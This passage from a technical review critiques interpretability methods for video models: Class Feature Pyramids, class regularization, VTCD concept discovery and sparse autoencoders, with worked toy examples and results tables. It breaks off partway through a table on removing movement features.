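The feature-wise visualization has one overlay on the clip for each kernel in a layer. To make it, the method averages the activation maps of the earlier channels that passed the threshold for that kernel, then stretches the average to the size of the clip. The overlay for "rubbing" would therefore show where finger edges and sideways flicker were active, rather than where the rubbing channel itself was active. Both features would count equally, whatever their weights.

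The layer-wise picture combines all selected channels of one layer into a single overlay, adding each channel once for every later kernel that selected it. If finger edges feed three selected kernels and metal edges feed one, finger edges get three times the weight. The overlay summarizes the layer compactly, but its brightness depends on the number of links as well as the channels' activity, so a moderately active channel with many links can look brighter than a very active one with few.

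Both pictures use the spline interpolation of *Saliency Tubes* and are similarly coarse in late layers. In *heat_tubes_mfnet_pytorch.py*, a script for drawing such overlays, the last activation map has 8 × 7 × 7 values, while the clip has 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. Each value therefore spreads over two frames and 32 × 32 pixels. When an overlay seems to follow the edge of a knife, much of its smooth outline comes from the interpolation.

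### Skip connections, groups and branches

The back-step assumes that each layer takes its input from the layer directly before it and that each kernel covers all of that layer's channels. Many 3D networks violate one of these assumptions, and Stergiou and colleagues handle both cases by padding the network with artificial kernels.

**Residual connections.** A residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so channel 40 after the block is the sum of channel 40 before the block and channel 40 of the convolutions' output. The method represents the skip connection by a tensor of ones, so every channel selected after the block always leads back to the same channel before it, in addition to any channels found by stepping back through the convolutions.

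Because the gate is fixed open, the tree shows the skip connection regardless of how much it carried. If channel 40 has a value of 5 after the block, the skip connection may have contributed 4.9 and the convolutions 0.1, or the reverse. An analyst can estimate the skip connection's share with almost no extra computation, because the stored activations include the channel's value before the block.

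In a grouped convolution, each kernel covers only some of the channels. If 64 channels are split into 32 groups, for example, each kernel has slices for only two channels. The method expands the kernel to the full width of the layer so that its positions line up with the channels again.

Zero is the natural filler for the missing slices, but it can produce false links after min-max scaling. Suppose the two real products are −0.4 and 0.1. The 62 channels with no connection to the kernel have products of 0, which scale to 0.8. At θ = 0.6, all 62 would pass and appear in the tree as links. An implementation that fills with zeros needs to exclude these channels before scaling.

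Some blocks send the same input through parallel branches of unequal depth and then join the results. The method fills the gaps in the shorter branches with tensors of ones so that every branch has as many steps as the one with the most convolutions, and the layers of the tree line up. The padded steps pass selected channels through unchanged, which is correct as long as the real branch has no operation at that depth.

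Stergiou and colleagues conclude that their method works with any type of convolution, but it does need fixed weights between channels. Attention in a transformer computes its weights anew for each clip, so it has no kernel for this back-step to pool.

### The selection rule

The paper does not print step 4 as a comparison with θ. It passes each scaled value x through a shifted logistic function,

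`F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x + θ))`

and keeps the units with F above 0. But a logistic function is above 0 everywhere, so the printed rule keeps every unit in every layer. This cannot be what the researchers intended, since they describe the gate as a bottleneck that lets through only high activations.

The intended rule is most likely F > 0.5, which holds exactly when x > θ, and the toy example above uses this reading. Another possible reading, F > θ, fails at θ = 0.6, a threshold the paper uses. The top unit there has x = 1 and F = 0.599, so no unit would pass. The formula does not specify the comparison, so anyone reproducing the published pictures should check it in the code that accompanies the paper.

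If the rule is F > 0.5, the logistic function is unnecessary, because comparing x directly with θ selects the same units. The function doesn't produce a soft weighting either, since at θ = 0.6, F ranges only from 0.35 for the weakest unit to 0.60 for the strongest.

### What min-max scaling hides

Scaling gives the strongest unit in each comparison a value of 1, so it passes any threshold below 1, however small its effect. The products (0.02, 0.10, 0.18, 0.09) and (0.2, 1.0, 1.8, 0.9) scale to the same values, so the method would draw the same branch for both. If a kernel's inputs are all negative, the one that suppresses it least still scales to 1. For example, (−2, −1.5, −0.5) scales to (0, 0.33, 1), so the tree would show the third channel as the kernel's main source.

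The lowest product affects the scaling just as much. In the "washing hands" example, a fifth channel with a product of −7 would widen the range of products from 1.6 to 8.8. The original four channels would then scale to 0.82, 0.91, 1 and 0.90, and all of them, including the tiles, would pass θ = 0.6. A fifth channel with a product of +10 would instead push all four below 0.17. Neither addition would change the original four channels' contributions to the logit.

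θ is therefore a position between the weakest and the strongest unit, and the same θ can keep very different shares of the total in different layers. Stergiou and colleagues call the scaled values a probabilistic distribution, which may suggest shares, but they do not add up to one. In the toy example they add up to 1.94.

An analyst can avoid most of this by selecting on the unscaled products. They can, for example, rank the positive products and keep the largest until they cover a fixed proportion of the positive total. In the toy example, 80% of 3.9 is 3.12, so this rule would keep rubbing, hands and tap, which together contribute 3.7. Setting a minimum size for each product would stop the trace when a kernel has no input worth following. Strong negative products belong in a separate list, because a channel that lowers the "washing hands" score also helps explain the classification.

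### How pooling can remove a motion detector

Reducing a kernel slice to one number discards the order of its weights, and a 3D kernel's response to movement depends on that order. A slice with weights of (−1, 0, +1) over three frames detects change, but its average is 0. If the method pools by averaging, the product for that channel is also 0, however active the channel is.

The table shows one earlier channel passing through such a slice at a single point in the picture, with frames outside the clip set to zero.

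| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier channel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next frame minus previous frame | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later unit's average activity is 1/3, all from this one channel. Pooling by averages gives the channel a contribution of 1/3 × 0 = 0. In a layer where other channels have positive products, the channel falls below the threshold and is left out of the tree.

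The cause is the ReLU. Apart from effects at the edges of the clip, the average of a convolution's sums does equal the sum of its weights times the average of its input:

`average over t of Σ_d w_d · a_(t+d) = (Σ_d w_d) · (average of a)`

Average pooling therefore ranks the inputs correctly by their effect on the kernel's average sum before the ReLU. In the table, that sum is 0 because the rise and the fall cancel. But the ReLU then removes the fall, so later layers receive only the rise. Averaging cancels the most in kernels that respond to change and little in kernels that respond to steady appearance, whose sums have one sign over large parts of a clip. As a result, a tree built this way will tend to contain objects and backgrounds even when the network relies on movement.

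Taking the maximum weight instead of the average would keep the motion detector (−1, 0, +1), which would score 1. But (+1, 0, −1), which responds to the opposite change, would get the same score, and such kernels may be the only difference between "pushing something from left to right" and the reverse action. A slice like (−3, 0, 0.1) would also score a positive 0.1, even though it mostly suppresses the output.

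The paper calls the operation "Pool" but doesn't specify which kind. *Learning Class-Specific Features with Class Regularization for Videos* (Stergiou, Poppe and Veltkamp, 2020) describes a later method that averages activation maps over frames, height and width. Averaging is therefore the more likely choice in the earlier work, at least for the activations, but the earlier code may pool the kernels differently. A user can find out by entering a kernel with weights of (−1, 0, +1) and checking whether the code keeps the channel.

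Another method avoids pooling the weights. For a selected kernel, it computes each input channel's part of the sum at every position and time, then averages those parts only where the kernel's output was above zero. In the table, these are frames 2 and 3, where the channel supplied the whole sum, so it gets full credit. For a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel on a map of 8 × 14 × 14 values, this method takes about 42,000 multiplications per channel instead of one. But it is only necessary for selected kernels, and the network itself does the same work for every kernel whenever it processes a clip.

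### Six networks, five datasets and no ablation

Stergiou and colleagues applied the method to six 3D networks and five datasets. Three of the networks are 3D ResNets, which have residual connections, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. ResNeXt101-3D adds grouped convolutions, Multi-FiberNet divides its layers into slices called fibers, and I3D consists largely of blocks with parallel branches. Kinetics-400, UCF-101 and HMDB-51 contain general human actions, while EPIC-Kitchens and EGTEA Gaze+ contain kitchen activities filmed from the cook's point of view. They did not include Something-Something-v2, where the order of frames matters most.

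The numerical results are running times for three-layer back-steps on a machine with two GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards:

| Network | Time | θ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-3D | 21 ms | 0.55 |
| I3D | 23 ms | 0.65 |
| Multi-FiberNet | 24 ms | 0.6 |
| ResNet152-3D | 31 ms | 0.6 |
| ResNet101-3D | 39 ms | 0.6 |
| ResNeXt101-3D | 70 ms | 0.6 |

These times are short enough to trace thousands of clips, which makes averages over a whole class practical. The 152-layer ResNet takes less time than the 101-layer one at the same threshold, so the time does not simply grow with network size. The number of channels that pass the threshold probably matters too. The times cover only the end of each network. Stergiou and colleagues note that reaching earlier layers takes longer, because the general features there have many more connections to later features.

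The thresholds range from 0.55 to 0.65 in the timing test and from 0.65 to 0.8 in the pictures of general actions, and they reach 0.84 in the kitchen pictures. Stergiou and colleagues adjusted them to the complexity of each network so that enough features would remain. This is a sensible way to get a readable picture, but the number of units in a tree then depends on the analyst's threshold as much as on the network, so a tree with few branches is not evidence that the network uses few features.

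The rest of the evidence is pictures. For a clip of someone building with Lego, the ResNets' overlays concentrate on the hands as they pick up or join pieces, or on the pile of pieces. Multi-FiberNet's overlays break up into many small regions. Stergiou and colleagues attribute this to its kernels, which each process only some of the layer's channels. This is reasonable, but the networks differ in other ways too and the thresholds were not all equal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fibers.

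The overlays for the kitchen clips come close to the hierarchy that a feature path should reveal. For a "cut" action, one kernel's overlay is bright where the knife meets the carrot and then follows the knife and the hands. For "open", the overlay brightens when the lid comes off and the two parts of the box separate. A "wash" clip from EGTEA Gaze+ resembles the invented example of hand washing. Near the output, its overlays cover the hands, the sink and the water. Further back they narrow to the water, and further back still they cover the tap and the edges of the sink.

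Like any heatmap, these overlays show where a channel is active but not which feature activates it. A channel that is bright over running water might respond to any flickering highlight, so that last sequence doesn't establish that the network builds "washing" from "water", and "water" from "tap" and "sink".

The paper also reports no ablation, so the trees remain hypotheses about causes. A simple test would be to remove the selected channels and compare the effect with removing the same number of random channels from the same layers.

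### The "insert" clip that the network read as "put"

Multi-FiberNet classified one EPIC-Kitchens clip as "put" when the correct label was "insert". Stergiou and colleagues traced both classes on this clip. The bright regions of the two traces almost coincide in the two columns of pictures nearest the output. The researchers concluded that the network recognises the two actions from similar features and distinguishes them only by kernels whose importance is below the threshold.

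If they are right, the method discarded exactly the kernels that caused the error. A toy version shows how this can happen:

| Channel | Contribution to "insert" | Scaled | Contribution to "put" | Scaled | "Put" minus "insert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hand | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Held object | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Container opening | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Flat surface | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
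| Logit | 4.1 | | 4.4 | | 0.3 |

At θ = 0.6 both traces keep the moving hand and the held object, so they look the same. Yet "put" scores higher only because the flat surface adds 0.6 to it. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would bring the surface into the "put" trace and the opening into the "insert" trace, but in a real layer with hundreds of channels it would also bring in many others. Starting from the logit difference is more selective. The last column scales to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 1, so θ = 0.6 keeps only the flat surface. Using the difference only requires replacing the class weights in step 2 with the weights for "put" minus the weights for "insert".

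The large kernels that appear in both traces could also have caused the error, so the pictures do not prove that the decisive kernels fell below the threshold. If the moving hand contributed 2.0 to "insert" and 2.3 to "put", and everything else were equal, it would pass the threshold in both traces and still be the only cause of the error. The overlays would hide this difference if the drawing code rescales each map separately. For instance, *heat_tubes_mfnet_pytorch.py* rescales each class's map to run from 0 to 1, so two classes with the same pattern look equally bright even if one has ten times the contribution.

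Traces whose regions overlap also do not necessarily share kernels, since different channels can be active in the same place. A reader could answer all of these questions from a list of the selected channel numbers and their unscaled products for both classes. For a misclassified clip, this list is more useful than the overlays.

### Selecting layer by layer or scoring a whole path

Even with exact contributions, choosing the strongest units one layer at a time can miss the strongest path. For example, a network might have two late units, A and B, and three early units, u, v and w. To keep the arithmetic simple, no sums are negative in this example, so every contribution passes straight through to the logit.

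| | Through A | Through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From u | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| From v | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| From w | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

A method that keeps one unit per layer selects A, because 1.8 is more than 1.0, and then v, because 0.7 is the largest part of A. The resulting path carries 0.7. The path from u through B carries 1.0, but the method has already dropped B. The result also doesn't show that u accounts for more than half of the logit over both routes. Keeping more units per layer makes such omissions less likely but produces a larger tree.

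The alternative is to score units in different layers together. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a measure for image transformers. Each path contains one neuron from each layer, and the score measures their joint influence on the output.

Scoring every possible path is infeasible, because a transformer with 12 blocks and 3,072 MLP neurons in each has about 7 × 10⁴¹ of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore also build the path one layer at a time, but they choose each neuron by its joint influence with the neurons already on the path. This search can miss the best path because it does not revisit earlier choices. Its advantage over the back-step in Class Feature Pyramids is that it measures each candidate's effect on the model's output rather than only on the next kernel.

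They reported that their paths influenced the output more than paths from the methods they compared against, and that the selected neurons preserved much of the models' ability to classify images. These results concern image models. Limiting a path to one neuron per layer is also a severe restriction for an action such as washing hands, because the hands, water and tap would need separate branches. For a 3D network, an analyst could combine the two approaches by using back-steps to produce a few dozen candidate paths and then scoring each whole path by its effect on the logit.

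### Tying features to classes during training

A year after Class Feature Pyramids, three members of the same group tried to make class-specific channels easier to find by changing the network. Their method, class regularization, adds a small stage after a block of convolutions. The stage averages each channel over the clip and compares the averages with the class weights from the end of the network, using a learned conversion to fit those weights to the block's number of channels. It takes the best-matching class as the block's prediction, then multiplies each channel by a factor near 1, raising the channels that matter for that class and lowering the others.

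A setting called the affection rate, A, limits the change. According to the paper, the factors are centred on 1 and span a width of 2(1 − A), so they range from about 0.9 to 1.1 at a rate of 0.9, and from about 0.6 to 1.4 at a rate of 0.6. In the ResNets, the rate falls from 0.9 after the earliest block to 0.6 after the last, because early predictions are less reliable and should have less influence.

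Tracing is easier because every such block has its own class weights over its own channels. An analyst can see which channels are associated with "bowling" at a middle layer without stepping back through all the layers above it, avoiding the errors that accumulate over several back-steps. For a baseball clip, the three most amplified kernels corresponded to the bat, the field and the bat's movement.

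At a middle layer, the overlays for two bowling clips mainly separate the foreground from the background. At the final layer, the focus in one clip moves from the player to a wallpaper with a picture of a ball and pins, while in the other it lies between the player's hand and the ball. The wallpaper case looks like static bias, and Stergiou and colleagues interpret it as a preference for a strong still image when something hides the action or its objects.

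Accuracy on Kinetics-400 rose for all three networks they tested:

| Network | Without | With class regularization |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 65.29% | 67.74% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 63.96% | 65.33% |
| I3D | 66.42% | 67.85% |

Some of the largest gains were for actions that people can recognise from the movement, such as jogging (15.6%) and bench pressing (9.1%). The evidence is weaker on the two smaller datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, where the researchers used McNemar's test to check whether two models' errors differ by more than chance. The stated values range from 2.48 to 3.40, below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level, yet the paper describes the difference for Wide ResNet50 as significant at that level. The Kinetics-400 gains come from about 20,000 validation videos, so sampling error is a less likely explanation. However, the paper describes fine-tuning the networks after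 adding the new stages, and this additional training may account for part of the improvement.

Class regularization cannot explain a classifier that is already in use, because adding it changes the activations, and a path traced afterward describes the modified network. The class predictions made at each block also feed back into the computation. If a block wrongly predicts "bowling", it amplifies bowling channels, which will then look important in the trace.

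The guesses do provide a useful measurement of where class information appears in a network. On UCF-101, the paper's test counts for the regularized ResNet101 give the number of correct guesses among 914 clips:

| After block | Correct guesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2% |
| 2 | 53 | 6% |
| 3 | 782 | 86% |
| 4 | 809 | 89% |

Guessing at random among 101 classes would be right about 1% of the time. One can therefore tell little about the action from the average activity of channels in the first two blocks, at least with this kind of readout, and most of the class information becomes readable in the third block. Stepping back from a class score in such a network should find fairly specific channels in the last two blocks, but mostly channels that serve many classes once it reaches the second. The trees for "washing hands" and "riding a bike" may therefore share most of their early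 channels.

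## Finding and ranking concepts in a video transformer

The back-step in Class Feature Pyramids relies on fixed weights between channels, which attention does not have. Even in a convolutional network, one channel may respond to several concepts or carry only part of one. Instead of using channels as units, an analyst can record a layer's activity on many clips and treat each recurring pattern as a unit. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method for video transformers, called Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD). It cuts each clip into regions, groups similar regions from different clips into concepts, and ranks the concepts by how much the model's performance depends on them.

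### Cutting a clip into tubelets

VTCD examines one attention head at a time. It records the head's key vector for each token, because keys had produced the most meaningful clusters in earlier work. The SLIC algorithm then divides the clip into connected regions of tokens with similar keys. SLIC is a variant of k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. SLIC also takes position into account, and its compactness setting controls the balance between regular, compact regions and regions that follow the features closely.

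Kowal and colleagues call the regions tubelets because a region can follow a hand through several frames, like a tube. They set SLIC to produce 12 tubelets per clip and average the keys inside each to get one vector per tubelet.

Earlier methods for images divided the pixels instead, into patches of similar colour or random crops. A video has far too many possible segments for that, and colour boundaries may not match the distinctions the model makes. For example, a head that tracks a cup can produce a single tubelet for it even if the cup is striped.

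### Grouping tubelets into concepts

With 30 clips and 12 tubelets per clip, each head supplies up to 360 vectors. VTCD groups them by convex non-negative matrix factorisation. Let the columns of a matrix T be the tubelet vectors. The method looks for two matrices without negative entries, G and C, that minimise

`‖T − TGC‖²`

The weights in each column of G add up to one, so each column of TG is a weighted average of tubelets. This average is the centre of a concept. The columns of C give the amount of each concept in each tubelet.

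Suppose a head's keys have only two dimensions. Two tubelets over hands have the key vectors (2, −1) and (4, −1), and one over water has (−1, 3). Averaging the two hand vectors gives a "hands" concept at (3, −1), and the water vector alone gives a "water" concept at (−1, 3). A tubelet over wet hands, at (2, 2), is the sum of the two concepts.

Ordinary non-negative factorisation can't be used on these vectors because some of their entries are negative, as is common in transformers. The convex version requires only the weights to be non-negative. The paper's formula stores one tubelet per row, not per column, which would make the averages run over the dimensions of the keys. This arrangement is the first thing to check when reproducing the method.

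The number of concepts per head depends on a silhouette score, which measures how well each tubelet fits its own group compared with the nearest other group. Each concept belongs to one head in one layer, and its mask on any clip is the set of tokens that its tubelets cover.

### Ranking concepts by random masking

One way to rank concepts is to mask each in turn, setting the features under its mask to zero, and measure how far performance falls. Kowal and colleagues note that this works well for convolutional networks, but that masking a concept has little effect in transformers, which are robust to small changes in their attention layers. Other heads often carry similar information, and the residual stream preserves what earlier blocks added.

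Their alternative, Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS), masks a large share of the concepts at once, across all heads and layers, and repeats this with thousands of random selections. The importance of concept i is

`s_i = (1/K) · Σ_k [ D(ỹ, y) − D(ŷ_k, y) ] · 1[c_i ∈ C_k]`

K is the number of random selections, and C_k is the set of concepts masked in selection k. The correct answer is y, the intact model predicts ỹ, and the masked model predicts ŷ_k. D is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. The last factor is 1 if selection k includes concept i and 0 otherwise, so the score adds up the drops in performance from every selection that removed the concept. For their rankings, Kowal and colleagues used each model's training loss as D, except for one model, for which they used the target class's logit. A higher loss means worse performance, so the sign has to be reversed when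 D is a loss.

A toy model shows why this works. Two heads both detect hands, and the model classifies correctly as long as at least one of them remains. A third concept, tiles, has no effect. The table covers all eight possible selections, each used once.

| Concept | Drop when masked alone | CRIS score | Mean drop when masked, minus mean drop when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, head A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
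| Hands, head B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tiles | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Masking one concept at a time makes all three look useless. CRIS ranks the hands above the tiles, but the tiles still get a positive score because one of the selections that masked both hands also masked the tiles. CRIS scores therefore rank concepts by importance but don't measure each one's share of the output. The last column removes the tiles' undeserved credit by comparing selections with and without the concept, which needs no additional runs.

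Masking also removes more than the concept. If a head stores information about a cup and its contents in the same tokens, masking "cup" deletes both.

### Removal curves and the "spill" classes

Kowal and colleagues ran VTCD on 30 randomly chosen videos at a time, using all heads and layers. They concentrated on two transformers, TCOW and VideoMAE. TCOW was trained on synthetic videos to track a chosen object even when something hides it. VideoMAE learned by reconstructing hidden parts of clips, and the researchers used a version fine-tuned to classify actions on Something-Something-v2. They ranked VideoMAE's concepts with 4,000 random masks and used 8,000 for TCOW because its ranking took longer to settle.

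The researchers tested each ranking by removing concepts from most to least important and measuring performance as they went. If the ranking is good, performance should collapse early. They also removed concepts in the opposite order, in which case performance should stay high for as long as possible. The table summarises the performance curves for two ways of dividing the clips and two ways of ranking the concepts.

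| Regions and ranking | TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, one concept masked at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, CRIS | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

For the action classifier, most of the improvement came from CRIS. For TCOW, the only large improvement came from the tubelets.

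With the tubelets held fixed, CRIS also did far better than single masking or a random order. Integrated gradients matched CRIS on TCOW but did much worse on VideoMAE, where the results are averages over ten randomly chosen classes. The comparison favours CRIS somewhat, because the test masks many concepts together, as CRIS does when ranking them.

VideoMAE's accuracy on a target class actually rose when the researchers removed the least important concepts, up to about 70% of them. Kowal and colleagues attribute this to the removal of concepts that are irrelevant to that class. They used the effect to shrink the model for six classes in which something spills, such as "spilling something onto something" and "pouring something into something until it overflows". They ranked whole heads on training videos, pruned the lowest-ranked ones, and tested the result on validation videos:

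| Heads pruned | Accuracy on the six classes | Computation (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads the model does not need to recognize these six classes. But the figures cover only these classes. Pruning may have removed evidence for competing classes. If so, the model would predict spills more often, which would make it label more spill clips correctly but also mislabel other clips as spills.

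### The concepts behind "dropping something into something"

For the class "dropping something into something", the most important concept in VideoMAE covers the object until it is dropped, and then both the object and its container. The second covers the container but not the object, so its mask forms a ring. Together, these two concepts could help the model distinguish this class from dropping something behind or in front of something, since the hand and the falling object look much alike in all three. The third concept comes from an early layer and covers the same part of the frame throughout the clip, regardless of what appears there.

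TCOW's leading concepts suggest a similar division of work. The highest-ranked one, in layer 5, marks the target and other objects that resemble it in appearance and position. Another, in layer 9, follows the target through the whole video, and a third, in layer 3, marks a fixed region at the top left (layer numbers are from the project page, *VTCD*). Kowal and colleagues infer that the model picks out possible distractors in the middle layers and uses them to track the target more accurately in later layers.

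VTCD shows that layer 5 contains the distractor concept, that layer 9 contains the target concept, and that performance depends on both. It doesn't show that layer 9 uses the distractor concept. Layer 9 could compute the target concept from other information in the residual stream, while the distractor concept affects the output by another route.

### Position early, objects midway, events late

To find out whether other models have similar concepts, Kowal and colleagues compared four: TCOW, the fine-tuned VideoMAE, a VideoMAE without the fine-tuning, and InternVideo, which learned to match videos and images with text. They kept the most important 15% of concepts in each model and looked for sets of four, one from each model, whose masks covered the same parts of the clips. They scored each set by dividing the volume that all four masks share by the volume that at least one covers. They found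 40 such sets with an average score of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets of four.

In early layers, the shared concepts divide the clip into connected blocks of space and time. In the middle layers they follow individual objects, and every model except TCOW also has concepts that follow hands. In late layers they correspond to events, except in InternVideo, which was trained mainly on images. Three of the models mark a container before an object drops into it, and two track the object in the hand until its release.

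VTCD ranks each concept by its importance to the output but doesn't measure links between concepts, so it can't show whether positions combine into objects and objects into events. The order in which these concepts appear across the layers is consistent with such a hierarchy, but many other patterns of connection would produce the same order. A late "object falling into container" concept might build on the mid-layer object concepts, or it might come from earlier features that VTCD never grouped into a concept.

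The object concepts at least match real objects fairly well in one case where the right answer is known. For TCOW's synthetic videos, the researchers compared the best-matching concepts with the true outlines:

| Overlap with the true outline | Containers | Occluders | Target object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from random crops | 43.3% | 31.5% | 3.0% |
| VTCD concepts | 73.8% | 69.7% | 19.2% |
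| TCOW's own output | 78.2% | 76.8% | 36.8% |

VTCD scores close to the model's trained output for containers and occluders, the objects that hide the target, but gets only about half the trained output's score for the target itself. Each score comes from the best match among many concepts, so the results show that VTCD found a good container concept, but not that its concepts are good in general.

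Kowal and colleagues point out two limits in how VTCD forms regions. An analyst has to set SLIC's compactness by hand for each model, and their values ranged from 0.01 for TCOW to 0.15 for InternVideo. Compactness also makes it hard to find concepts that are not confined to one place. Camera movement affects the whole picture, and "two hands moving apart" occupies two separate regions. If an action depends on such a concept, its path could lack a branch only because VTCD cannot form that concept.

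### Sparse autoencoders as another source of units

A sparse autoencoder does not divide a clip into regions. It learns a set of directions in a layer's activity and gives each token a strength along every direction. The autoencoder is a small network trained on the activity of a larger one, which stays unchanged. For a token's vector x it computes

`f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)`
`x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec`

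The vector f has one entry for each learned feature, and usually several times as many entries as x, to allow for superposition. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero, either by penalising the sum of the entries or, in the TopK version, by keeping only the k largest.

In the earlier two-channel example, hands had the direction (1, 0), a tap (0, 1) and a bicycle wheel (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder with these three features can encode a cycling clip's activity of (0.7, 0.7) either as the wheel at strength 1 or as hands and tap at 0.7 each. The sparsity penalty is 1 for the wheel and 1.4 for the pair, so training favours the wheel. Sparsity thus recovers a concept that no single channel represents. However, the autoencoder would also activate the wheel feature for a washing clip with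 exactly the same activity.

The method came to vision from language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how to apply it to image transformers. The researchers train the autoencoder on randomly sampled patch activations from one layer's residual stream. A user can then select a patch in a picture, see which features are active there, and look up other pictures that activate them.

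An analyst first has to record a video model's activity on thousands of clips. The open-source toolkit Prisma supports this for the video transformer families ViViT, which trains on labelled videos, and V-JEPA, which trains without labels and preceded V-JEPA 2. Its model class, HookedViT, captures each layer's activity for inspection or for training sparse autoencoders. Prisma supplies the recordings and the units, but the analyst still has to rank the units and test their effects.

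### Features that flicker from frame to frame

A feature that represents a hand should stay active as long as the hand is visible. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features in ordinary TopK autoencoders often don't stay active in this way. They trained autoencoders on activations from VideoMAE and the image encoder DINOv2, using 10,000 clips from Something-Something-v2. The autoencoders had 6,144 features, with 64 active per token.

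Stability here means the correlation between a feature's activity in one frame and the next. For DINOv2, it was 0.435 in the original activity but only 0.277 in the autoencoder's features. It drops because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 most active features, so a small change in the picture can move a feature from 64th to 65th place and cut its activity to zero. In a feature path, a concept could then appear to matter in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6.

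To reduce the flicker, Dokme and Vishwanath added a training term that rewards similar features at the same position in successive frames. Some versions also use what they call Matryoshka grouping, which reserves a fifth of the features for a coarse description of the activity that has to work without the other features. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained to recognise actions from the features.

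| DINOv2 features | Variance explained | Frame-to-frame correlation | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activity | | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 45% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With the temporal term | 32% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal term and grouping | 33% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for stability | 28% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The most stable version is steadier than the activity it is supposed to describe, so some of the steadiness must come from the autoencoder. That may suit someone who wants to track an object, but it is a poor sign for an explanation of the model. A bigger concern is that even the standard version fails to explain more than half of the variance in the activity. A path through its features leaves out anything the classifier uses from the unexplained part.

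Accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of the features. When Dokme and Vishwanath froze the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder, accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 19.7% with learned directions. On Kinetics-400, where the camera moves more, the standard autoencoder lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the temporal term raised it to 30.5%.

Dokme and Vishwanath also zeroed out the ten features with the largest weights in the linear classifier. With the temporal term, this lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. But removing the top 100 features lowered accuracy only to 16.1%. They attribute such reversals to features with positive and negative weights that partly offset each other. All of these tests used a classifier the researchers trained on the autoencoder's output, so they don't show which features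 a video model's own classifier uses.

A common measure of whether a feature stands for a single concept also proved unreliable for comparing models. It measures how similar the clips that most strongly activate the feature are to one another. VideoMAE's features scored 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36 when similarity was calculated using each model's own representations. When it was calculated for both using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each scored about 0.68.

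### Which features respond to movement

A feature that seems to respond to leftward movement might only respond to a hand on the left side of the picture. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, devised a way to tell the two apart. They made 3,000 synthetic 16-frame videos of a white ball moving across a grey background. The ball starts at a random point in an area larger than the screen, so in every frame it is equally likely to be at any point on the screen.

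A static feature responds only to the ball's current position. Averaged over the videos, its response is therefore the same number μ in every frame. If τ_t is the ball's speed in frame t and τ̄ the average speed, the feature's expected covariance with speed is

`(1/T) · Σ_t μ · (τ_t − τ̄) = 0`

because deviations from an average always add up to zero. If a feature's covariance is reliably different from zero, the feature must be using information from other frames or the frame's place in the clip. The test repeats this for horizontal and vertical velocity, acceleration and direction. It doesn't reveal which of these properties the feature represents, since one property may vary along with another.

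Li and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of several models. They trained sparse autoencoders with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK to avoid the flicker that Dokme and Vishwanath reported.

| Model | Autoencoder features flagged | Share | Share of the layer's own dimensions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 of 6,144 | 1.8% | 92.1% |
| VideoMAE | 172 of 6,144 | 2.8% | 70.3% |
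| V-JEPA 2 | 62 of 8,192 | 0.8% | 28.7% |
| TimeSformer | 13 of 6,144 | 0.2% | 55.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 6,144 | 0% | 0% |

DINOv2 is the control, because it processes frames separately and cannot represent movement. The low shares for the video models are probably underestimates, because most of the autoencoder features never became active on a white ball, and the test cannot detect a feature that responds only to hands or to pouring water. The high shares in the last column fit the earlier point that single coordinates of the residual stream mix many concepts, so most of them carry a little movement information.

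Li and colleagues then removed the flagged directions from the models and measured accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something-v2. For comparison, they removed the same number of features that showed no sign of responding to movement, or the same number of unflagged features chosen at random.

| Model | Features removed | Intact | Movement features removed | Static features removed | Random features removed |
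|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
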